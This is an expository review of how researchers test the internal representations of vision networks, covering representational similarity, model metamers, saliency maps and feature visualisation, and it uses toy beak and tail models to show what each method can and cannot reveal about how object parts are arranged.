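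The comparisons by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used CNNs trained for object categorisation, and other training methods may give different results. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* compared responses to faces, scenes and objects at full size and at a third of the width and height. Brain regions that respond more strongly to faces or scenes still did so at the smaller size, while features from self-supervised networks were partly tolerant of the change. This comparison does not show whether the relations among individual objects also stayed the same.

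Adding a second object to an image tests how representations combine. *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* (Mocz, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a human brain region that processes objects, the response to a pair is close to the average of the responses to each object alone. If a duck alone produces a response of 8 and a teapot alone a response of 2, the pair produces about 5. The same study found that CNNs represent pairs differently. An average shows which object is on the left only if the responses to single objects already depend on position, so averaging alone cannot explain how people represent an arrangement of objects.

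### How different features can produce the same similarities

Two systems can have a high RSA score even if they respond to different features. Suppose the unit in the earlier example responds to how angular an object's outline is, with activities of 1, 2 and 6 for the duck, swan and bicycle. A second system responds only to surface texture, with activities of 10, 12 and 20. The distances between its activities are 2, 10 and 8, twice those of the first system, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1.

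If the researcher covers the bicycle in feathers, its outline stays the same, but the texture system's response might fall from 20 to 11. The distances in that system would then be 2, 1 and 1, and the correlation with the outline system would drop to −0.97, even though neither system has changed. The two systems looked alike on the original images because shape and texture varied together in those images.

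Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, demonstrated both effects with two mathematical functions. They represented each object as a point in a two-dimensional space. One function depended on the straight-line distance between two points, and the other on the angle between their directions from the origin. For a set of birds and bicycles, points that were far apart also lay in different directions, so the two functions produced very similar patterns of distances. For a set of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle were no longer closely related, so the correlation between the two patterns was low.

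They then found the same problems with recordings from monkey and human brains. Such confounds are plausible in ordinary image collections because animals differ from vehicles in many ways, and a system that responds to any one of these differences can group the images into animals and vehicles.

A related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), makes it possible to test equivariance without knowing T'. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate the similarity between every two activity vectors for a set of images, then do the same for rotated copies of those images. If K and K' are the two tables of similarities after centring, then

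CKA = ⟨K, K'⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K'‖),

where ⟨K, K'⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. If T' only rotates, reflects or reorders the activity vectors, all the similarities stay the same and CKA is 1. A lower value rules out this kind of equivariance, but a value of 1 does not show that the network follows any particular rule. Nor does a low value show that the network has lost information, because relabelling its outputs can lower CKA without losing any.

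*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces a measure that assumes T' in advance and uses very small transformations. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to networks that process sets of points, an exactly equivariant network scored worst and an untrained network scored best, whereas CKA ranked the networks correctly. The untrained network looked stable because it hardly responded to changes in its input.

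Training on rotated images usually brings a network closer to equivariance, but Schlesinger and colleagues found an exception when the task was to add colour to images. They suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position. Gruver and colleagues suggest that training data may matter as well as architecture, since vision transformers have no explicit built-in bias towards equivariance. The usual effect of training on rotated images is consistent with this.

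### Drawings that a network cannot name

A network's behaviour and the similarity of its internal activity across image types can support opposite conclusions about it. In *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) showed VGG-16 photographs, detailed line drawings and much simpler sketches of the same 42 objects. They also asked 480 people to name the objects, showing each person only one type of picture. People named nearly all of them. The network did well on the photographs but poorly on the drawings and sketches.

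The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the network's responses to the three types of picture. For each type, they calculated the distance between the network's responses to every pair of the 42 objects, giving 861 distances. Up to the fourth pooling layer, the distances for drawings were similar to those for photographs, but the similarity dropped sharply after that layer. The comparison between sketches and photographs showed the same pattern more weakly.

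The RSA results suggest that VGG-16's middle layers can represent what a drawing shows, although the labels alone might imply that the network cannot. But these results are open to the objection raised by Dujmović and colleagues. The drawings depicted the same objects as the photographs, so a crude feature such as how tall and thin each object was could have made the distances similar.

A further experiment partly answers this objection. Singer and colleagues froze the layers up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the later ones on about 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network could then name drawings about as well as photographs. The frozen layers must already have carried enough information to tell drawn objects apart, and crude proportions would hardly be enough for that. Sketches remained difficult, possibly because recognising them depends more on overall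 shape.

The retrained network shows that the information was usable, but not that the original network used it. To show that it did, researchers need to change activity inside that network and check whether its output changes in the predicted way, as Doshi and colleagues did when they blocked attention between patches. The effect should also be specific. For example, changing only the activity that carries a beak's position should affect judgements about where the beak is, but not about its colour.

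### Images that match only inside the network

The tests so far begin with a transformation chosen by the researcher, so they can miss invariances that nobody thought to look for. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used a more open-ended method based on model metamers. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activity in one layer of a network as a given photograph does.

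To make one, Feather and colleagues record the layer's activity, A, for a photograph. They begin with an image of random noise, whose activity is A', and repeatedly adjust its pixels to reduce

‖A − A'‖ / ‖A‖.

The network's weights do not change. The researchers accept the resulting image as a metamer only if the network gives it the same label as the photograph and the two images produce much more similar activity than random pairs of images do. The metamer can still differ from the photograph in any way to which the layer is invariant.

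People then chose one of 16 categories for each metamer. If human vision shared all of the network's invariances, people should recognise the metamer of a duck photograph as a duck. They recognised metamers from early layers fairly well, but often could not recognise those from late layers. This happened with CNNs, vision transformers, networks trained on images with captions, and networks trained without labels. Some changes to architecture or training made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every network, late-layer metamers remained much harder to recognise than ordinary images.

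Other networks also tended to have trouble recognising the metamers that people could not. Many of the invariances therefore seem specific to individual networks and unnecessary for object recognition.

Metamers also limit what can be concluded from a probe. If a probe on a late layer indicates that a duck's beak is above its tail, its output will be nearly the same for the duck's metamer, even if people see neither a beak nor a tail. The layer's activity therefore does not guarantee that people would see those parts in the image, or see them in that arrangement.

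The network may still be sensitive to arrangement in ordinary photographs. A late layer could track the positions of beaks and tails accurately across all such photographs and still have metamers that look like noise, because training does little to make the network distinguish a duck from a strange pattern that never appears in the training images. As Feather and colleagues acknowledge, the test can reveal invariances that people lack, but a network that passed might still lack some that people have.

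### Prediction scores and controlled experiments

Many researchers judge networks as models of human vision by how well their activity predicts brain responses. They typically record brain responses to a set of images, fit a linear map from a network's activity to those responses, and score the map's predictions on other images. These scores cover many images, and researchers do not have to guess in advance which features matter.

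Defenders of this approach do not claim that networks copy the brain in detail. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, whom Dujmović and colleagues quote, accepted that CNNs differ from brains in their biological details and perhaps in how they learn. He still concluded that their internal representations are "highly similar" to those in IT. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports good predictions from networks with many designs, and suggests that their shared structure, a deep series of small nonlinear filters, matters more than their differences.

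Critics argue that when a network predicts brain activity well, its accuracy does not show why the prediction works. In natural photographs, shape, texture and background vary together, so a network that responds to texture can predict activity in a brain region that responds to shape. These critics want researchers to judge models by how well they explain the results of experiments that change one variable to test a hypothesis, rather than by which model predicts best.

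The success of so many different networks at predicting brain responses supports part of this criticism. Their shared features may well explain this success, but a score that is high for all of them cannot show which one represents the arrangement of parts as people do. Feather and colleagues' metamer results also support the criticism. Four of the first five CNNs they tested ranked in the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, including the one ranked first, yet people had difficulty recognising the late-layer metamers of all five.

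More detailed comparisons can also reveal differences between networks and brains that broadly resemble each other. Some networks contain units that prefer faces or scenes, as certain brain regions do. But *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* found that these units did not reproduce important details of the human responses, such as the face region's about equal response to human and animal faces and the scene region's weaker response when a scene contains people.

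Controlled experiments use unfamiliar images, and a network's success in them can have more than one explanation. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) used nine invented shapes that could be tall, square or wide, and spiky, smooth or cube-like. People and the upper layers of CNNs grouped the shapes mainly by whether they were spiky, smooth or cube-like, while simpler models grouped them mostly by their overall proportions. Kubilius and colleagues concluded that CNNs learn to represent shape as people perceive it.

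Because these images separated the two features, the result is much more informative than a similarity score from ordinary photographs. But spikes and smooth curves are also local features of a contour, and Baker and colleagues later found that CNNs rely heavily on local contour. A network that only detected spikes would group the shapes the same way people do. Shapes with identical spikes in different arrangements would help show whether the network also represents how the spikes are arranged.

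## What saliency maps show about structure

Saliency maps mark the regions of a single image that contributed to a network's output. They are a popular way to explain what a network does because they are quick to make and often look convincing. It is less clear whether they can show how a network combines an object's parts.

### How the main maps work

Let S(x) be the network's score for one category, such as "duck", and let x_i be one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give formulas for three common maps:

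- **Input gradient:** ∂S/∂x_i. This is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
- **Gradient times input:** x_i × ∂S/∂x_i.
- **Integrated gradients:** (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα. Here x' is a baseline image, often entirely black, and the integral averages the gradient over all the blends between the baseline and the actual image.

Integrated gradients address a problem called saturation. If a photograph contains plenty of evidence for a duck, the network's duck score may have stopped rising, so the gradient is near zero even at the beak. The method's blends include fainter versions of the duck, for which the score is still rising.

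Grad-CAM uses the channels of a late layer instead of the pixels. Let A^k_ij be the activity of channel k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. As Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the method averages the gradient over each channel and uses the result to weight that channel:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

map_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij).

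In ResNet-50, this produces a 7 by 7 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the image. In a ViT, the patch vectors near the end of the network take the place of the channels.

### Maps of the toy models

The counting model ignores arrangement and computes b1 + b2 + t1 + t2, while the arrangement model computes b1 × t2. An image with a beak above a tail has inputs (b1, b2, t1, t2) = (1, 0, 0, 1). The table gives the maps in the same order, with an empty image as the baseline for integrated gradients. It includes the model that checks each cell separately and adds the results.

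| Model | Input gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Arrangement | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | ½, 0, 0, ½ |
| b1 + t2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

Gradient times input gives 1 to the beak and 1 to the tail in every model, so it cannot show which model's output depends on arrangement. Integrated gradients gives smaller values for the arrangement model, but only because that model's total score is 1 instead of 2. Researchers usually rescale maps before displaying or comparing them, which would remove this difference. If we treat beaks and tails as two channels, Grad-CAM gives both cells 1 in the counting model and ½ in the arrangement model, so rescaling makes these maps identical too.

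The input gradient distinguishes the counting model from the arrangement model. For the absent beak and the absent tail, it is 1 in the counting model, because adding either would raise the score, and 0 in the arrangement model. Multiplying the gradient by the input erases this difference, so the plain gradient is better for finding which absent features would have raised the network's score.

The plain gradient is the same for b1 × t2 and b1 + t2 when the beak and tail are both present. To tell the two models apart, a researcher can transform the image by removing the tail and then compute the gradient again. The beak's value stays at 1 in b1 + t2 but falls to 0 in the arrangement model, b1 × t2, because the beak's effect there depends on the tail.

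### Whether a map depends on what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect the network or mainly the photograph. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images, although they could only guess the labels of new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

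The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, since their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the threshold steps, failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels had positive and negative values, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Multiplying by the input helps explain why the outline remained, because a pixel with a value of 0 gets 0 in the map whatever the weights are. The toy models show the same effect at the absent parts.

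Critics questioned whether these tests isolate the network's influence on the map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the random-weights test as an experiment on cause and effect, in which other factors can confound the comparison. On tasks designed to address this confounding, guided backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient. The image itself is one possible confound, since maps of very different networks may all highlight a single object on a blank background when there is little else to highlight. A network with random weights can also carry useful information, as Alain and Bengio found with their probes, so its maps need not be meaningless.

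A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, since it shows only that the map depends on the weights. The two toy models have the same gradient-times-input map, even though changing the weights in either model would change its map.

### What some maps cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit, which applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline (or the average score, if there are several baseline images). It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have had on its own. Integrated gradients have both properties, and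 so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features.

Two models with one input each show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls steadily to 1. Both scores end 1 above the baseline score, so any complete method gives the input a value of 1 in both cases. But if these trends continued, a small increase in the input would raise the first score and lower the second. The plain gradients at the actual input, 1 and −2, show this difference.

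The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, with some baseline values outside the range the user cares about. The second is that the network comes from a family flexible enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear farther away. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most methods describe linear models correctly.

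Suppose a user wants to tell from the map whether a score rises or falls with a feature. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting one behaviour when it occurs, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the other occurs. Under these assumptions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1, so the map guarantees nothing better than guessing.

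This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the maps how the outputs would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The input gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on the three image collections every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so the results may apply less well to maps of larger regions such as a beak.

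Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. In one example, they calculate that, if the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to detect sensitivity to small changes in ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A transformation test also queries the model directly, but it needs far fewer images because the researcher chooses a few changes relevant to a specific hypothesis.

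### From CNNs to vision transformers

A saliency method that works well on one network may work badly on another. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks, including ResNet-50, a standard ViT and several newer transformers, using 1,000 photographs. For each network, they ranked the methods by how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35.

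The box test is also easy to pass, because the boxes covered 59% of the image on average. Nishankar and colleagues therefore measured what share of the map's total fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18 on this measure.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in outline | Input gradient, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
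| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

EfficientViT replaces standard attention with a form that needs less compute and spreads activity more evenly across the late layer. Nishankar and colleagues think this is why Grad-CAM often highlights the wrong place.

Both measures assume the network relied on the object. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, an accurate map of its evidence should score badly on both. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people can wrongly judge a map correct because it highlights what they would have used themselves.

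Faithfulness tests avoid this assumption by altering pixels and checking whether the output changes as the map predicts. But in the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, one widely used faithfulness score was close to zero for every method, so it could not be used to distinguish between them. The comparison used a single configuration with fewer repetitions than usual, so other settings might give clearer results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, lists several choices that affect such scores, including the size of the altered patches and what replaces them. Tests of shape and texture that shuffle or blur images have a similar difficulty.

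### Whether maps help people predict a network's answers

If a saliency map explains how a network classifies images, people who study several maps should get better at predicting how it will classify new ones. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's classifications and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted how the network would classify seven new images shown without maps.

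The table shows accuracy relative to a group that saw no maps, combined over the three rounds. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how far the score falls. The unrelated maps highlighted visually striking regions without using the network.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
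|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The network in the husky task had learned to rely on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Grad-CAM maps helped people discover this, and in the last round people who saw the maps predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for people who didn't. Saliency maps work well for this kind of question because knowing which part of the image the network uses is nearly enough to state its rule.

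None of the maps helped with the foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A map that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether their width or their pointed tips mattered. Maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike, which supports this explanation. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only three tasks and they also differed in other ways.

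Other studies also found limited benefits. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that maps helped people learn some features a CNN was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers to new images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies. Maps had no effect in some studies, while elsewhere they helped with some images and hurt with others.

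Maps can also leave people confident in a wrong explanation. In an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge how much a network relied on a picture and on its caption. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Matching networks' maps to people's

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared which parts of an image networks and people use to recognise objects. It used ClickMe, an online game in which people reveal the parts of an image that they think will help a partner recognise the object. People mostly chose animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

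Fel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the input gradient and the human map for each of 84 networks, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human group. DenseNet121, a CNN, had the highest score, 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the more accurate ones tended to match people less well. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%.

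The maps themselves may cause some of this disagreement. Nishankar and colleagues found that a smaller share of the input gradient fell on the object in the ViT than in ResNet-50, so the method may be less suitable for some newer networks. Many human maps also concentrate on the centre of the image. A single average human map, used for every image, matched individual human maps about as well as the middle-ranked networks did.

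Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the human maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, penalizes differences between the network's gradient and the human map at several levels of detail. A ViT's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy also improved.

People and networks may rely on the same parts of an image but use them differently, so Fel and colleagues ran a separate experiment. People and networks had to decide whether an image contained an animal when only some of its most important pixels were visible. The researchers varied the visible share from 1% to 100% and compared how quickly accuracy rose. The harmonised ViT became more like people on this test too, although its training had not included the task.

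This is evidence that matching the maps also changed the networks in other ways. But the test measures how much visible evidence an observer needs, which doesn't show how the observer relates the parts. Among the networks without the extra training, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches matched people most closely, yet it failed nearly all the object anagrams. So an observer can need about as much visible evidence as people do and still not represent how the parts are arranged.

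### Using a map to choose a transformation

A saliency map is more useful for studying structure when researchers can use it to choose what to change next. If a map of a duck photograph highlights the water, a researcher can replace the water with grass and leave the duck untouched. If the label changes, the network probably relies on the background, although the edit itself may also have affected the label.

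If the map highlights the beak and the tail, the researcher can test whether they contribute separately by removing each part alone and then both. The interaction between them is

I = S(both) − S(beak only) − S(tail only) + S(neither).

For the counting model, I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the arrangement model, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither part has any effect without the other. The model b1 + t2 also gives I = 0, so this test distinguishes it from the arrangement model, even though all the maps of the original image are identical for these two models after rescaling.

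An interaction alone does not show that the arrangement matters. The model (b1 + b2) × (t1 + t2), which gives the same score for the two parts in either order, also has an interaction of 1. A network that only adds up evidence can show an interaction too if its score levels off. The researcher would therefore also swap the parts and compare the scores. Regions that the map leaves blank also need testing, because the score can still depend on a region that integrated gradients or SHAP assigns a value of zero.

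## What feature visualisation shows about structure

Researchers use feature visualisation to find out what a unit responds to in general, not only in one photograph. Even if the synthesised image shows two eyes above a snout, the unit might not represent these parts in this arrangement. It might respond just as strongly to the same parts in other positions, or it might respond only to the fur around them.

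### How activation maximisation works

The standard procedure, activation maximisation, has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a response a(x) to maximise, where x is the image. It can be the activity of one neuron, the average activity of a channel, or the network's score for a category.
2. The software starts with an image of random noise.
3. It computes the gradient ∂a/∂x, as for the input-gradient map.
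4. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response, x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times. Only the image changes, while the network's weights stay the same.

On its own, this procedure usually fails because it produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing in a photograph (*Feature Visualization*, 2017). These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. Pooling and downsampling contribute to the problem by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes similar artefacts when the target is a combination of many units.

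Researchers therefore add regularisers, which favour more natural images. *SALVE* (2025), for example, maximises

a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x).

The first penalty discourages large pixel values. The second, total variation, discourages sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. In its simplest form, it adds up the absolute differences between them.

Suppose a unit receives a row of four pixels and responds with 5 to the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 and with 4 to the single edge 0, 0, 1, 1. The first penalty is the same for both rows, so we can leave it out of the comparison. The total variation is 3 for the stripes and 1 for the edge. The stripes therefore score higher when λ₂ = 0, by 5 to 4, but the edge scores higher when λ₂ = 1, by 3 to 2. The researcher sees a different pattern for the same unit only because λ₂ changed.

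Other regularisers have different drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step removes noise but also weakens real edges. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes. A learned prior, such as an image-generating model, gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from the prior and which from the network under study.

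### Optimal images for the toy models

The toy models have so few possible images that we can list every one that gives the highest score.

| Model | Images with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Counting, b1 + b2 + t1 + t2 | beak over tail, tail over beak, two beaks, two tails |
| (b1 + b2) × (t1 + t2) | beak over tail, tail over beak |
| Arrangement, b1 × t2 | beak over tail |
| b1 + t2 | beak over tail |

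A single optimised image could show a beak over a tail under any of the four models, so several images are more informative. If each run on the counting model is equally likely to end at any of its four best images, the chance that five runs all show a beak over a tail is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. Five such images would be good evidence against the counting model.

A strong regulariser can spoil this test. For example, a prior learned from ordinary images of birds would favour a beak over a tail. Every run on the counting model might then end with a beak, and the picture would show normal bird anatomy instead of what the model requires.

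Optimal images cannot distinguish b1 × t2 from b1 + t2, because the same single image maximises both. The researcher has to examine lower-scoring images, such as one with the beak alone.

To obtain varied images, *Feature Visualization* adds a diversity term that penalises similarity between the pictures' Gram matrices. These matrices do not record where features occur, which is a problem for studying how parts are arranged. Suppose a picture contains one beak and one tail, each represented by its own channel. Swapping the two parts leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the original and the swapped picture is 1, the maximum. Replacing the tail with a second beak lowers the similarity to 0.71, so the term would favour the second beak over the swap. In a real network, channels with larger receptive fields might respond differently after the swap, but a term that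 compared positions directly would be better for studying arrangement.

Varied images can still correct a mistaken impression of structure. One unit's optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, and one showed a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture. The diversity term can also add unrelated details, including eyes, so the images needed to be checked against photographs.

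### What people learn from the pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict a unit's activity. Ten people saw nine images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised reference images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance (50%) with no reference images. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs.

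A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and others. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was about 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs. Channels that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, so a poor choice of channels does not explain why photographs did better.

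Supporters of feature visualisation might object that the new images were also photographs, which favoured photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to understand how networks handle natural images. But the objection has some merit for questions about structure, because photographs will hardly ever show a tail above a beak, whereas an optimised image can, at least if the regulariser allows it.

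*Feature Visualization* also claims that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. For instance, dogs' eyes and faces nearly always appear together in photographs, but an optimised image might contain only the eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Their accuracy was 68% with synthesised reference images and 60% with no reference images. Photographs, partly blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthesised images all gave 66% to 67%, so the synthesised images had no clear advantage.

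Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier for people to predict than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. For every network, photographs helped people more than synthesised images did. Among the synthesised images, those from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes were much more helpful than those from the standard version.

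The test behind these scores was easy because each trial paired one of the unit's strongest activators in ImageNet with one of its weakest. For two networks, the researchers made the test slightly harder by drawing the photographs from around the 99th percentile of activity and the corresponding low end, and accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. Knowing what activates a unit most strongly therefore helped people very little in judging its more moderate responses.

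None of the three studies rearranged an object's parts, so even high accuracy would not show that people knew whether a unit depends on how the parts are arranged. A version of the task in which people predict the effect of swapping the parts would test this directly.

### Whether visualisations and photographs follow the same path

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how an ordinary InceptionV1 processes synthesised and natural images. They used the units of the last layer because each stands for a known category. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

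For each layer, they calculated three average rank correlations between patterns of activity: s for two photographs of the same category, d for photographs of different categories, and v for a photograph and a visualisation of the same category. They rescaled the result as

(v − d) / (s − d).

A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its category as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another category do. For example, if s = 0.5, d = 0.2 and v = 0.23, the result is 0.1.

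The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third, where we would expect some similarity because the procedure optimised the image for a unit in the last layer. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The low values in the middle layers are the most damaging, because researchers often describe those layers as responding to parts of objects. A picture that seems to contain a cat's ears and paws may activate quite different units from real ears and paws. However, some of the mismatch could come from layout, since visualisations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, while a photograph may show one object against a background. The check also covered one network and its output units, so it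 is weaker evidence about units only a few layers from the pixels.

Like the randomisation checks for saliency maps, this check can count against a method but cannot establish that the method is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that one can alter a network's visualisations without changing its ordinary behaviour.

### When a visualisation guarantees a prediction

The same study examines what a visualisation could guarantee even if the optimisation worked perfectly. Let f(x) be a unit's response to image x, with pixels and responses scaled between 0 and 1. The user receives the images that give the highest and lowest responses, along with the response values, f_max and f_min. The user may apply any rule to predict f(x) for other images.

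One simple rule ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. Its error can never exceed

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error if the user knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any rule and any such unit, another possible unit with the same visualisation would make the rule's worst error at least this large. A second theorem shows that the user cannot even reliably tell whether the unit's response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

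Feature visualisation can show which parts a unit responds to without showing how much each part matters. Suppose one unit computes 0.9b1 + 0.1t2 and another computes 0.1b1 + 0.9t2, where b1 is 1 if there is a beak at the top of the image, t2 is 1 if there is a tail at the bottom, and each is otherwise 0. Both units respond most to a beak over a tail (1) and least to an empty image (0), so their visualisations are identical. Yet a beak alone produces 0.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second.

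Geirhos and colleagues prove that feature visualisation reliably predicts a unit's response if that response is constant, or if it depends on a single input and follows a straight line. Knowing a strict enough limit on how steeply the response can change also lets one tell whether a new response is closer to its maximum or minimum. Ordinary networks are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

The result covers the worst case over all possible images, including noise, and assumes that the user has only the two extreme images. In practice, researchers can make several visualisations and look at photographs, which can rule out many alternatives. However, the models b1 × t2 and b1 + t2 show that even a complete set of best images may not be enough.

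Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the objective instead. It adjusts the image until the activities in earlier channels have nearly the same distribution as they do for suitable photographs, rather than maximising the unit's activity. For units inside the network, it gives more weight to activities that contribute to the unit under study.

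CLIP, a separate network, correctly classified 67% of VITAL's category images for ResNet-50 and 68% of those for a large ViT. For MACO, a leading earlier method, the figures were 13% and 4%. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images were also easier to describe and matched the units' reference photographs better. But an easily recognised image can still misrepresent the unit, especially if the method draws on photographs of the right category.

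Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they compared, including their own, VITAL, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. For VITAL, part of the reason may be that it compares distributions by sorting the activities in each channel, which discards their positions. In the toy models, a beak over a tail would match a tail over a beak perfectly. Only channels that respond to larger combinations of parts could distinguish the two.

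### Testing a visualisation with synthetic curves

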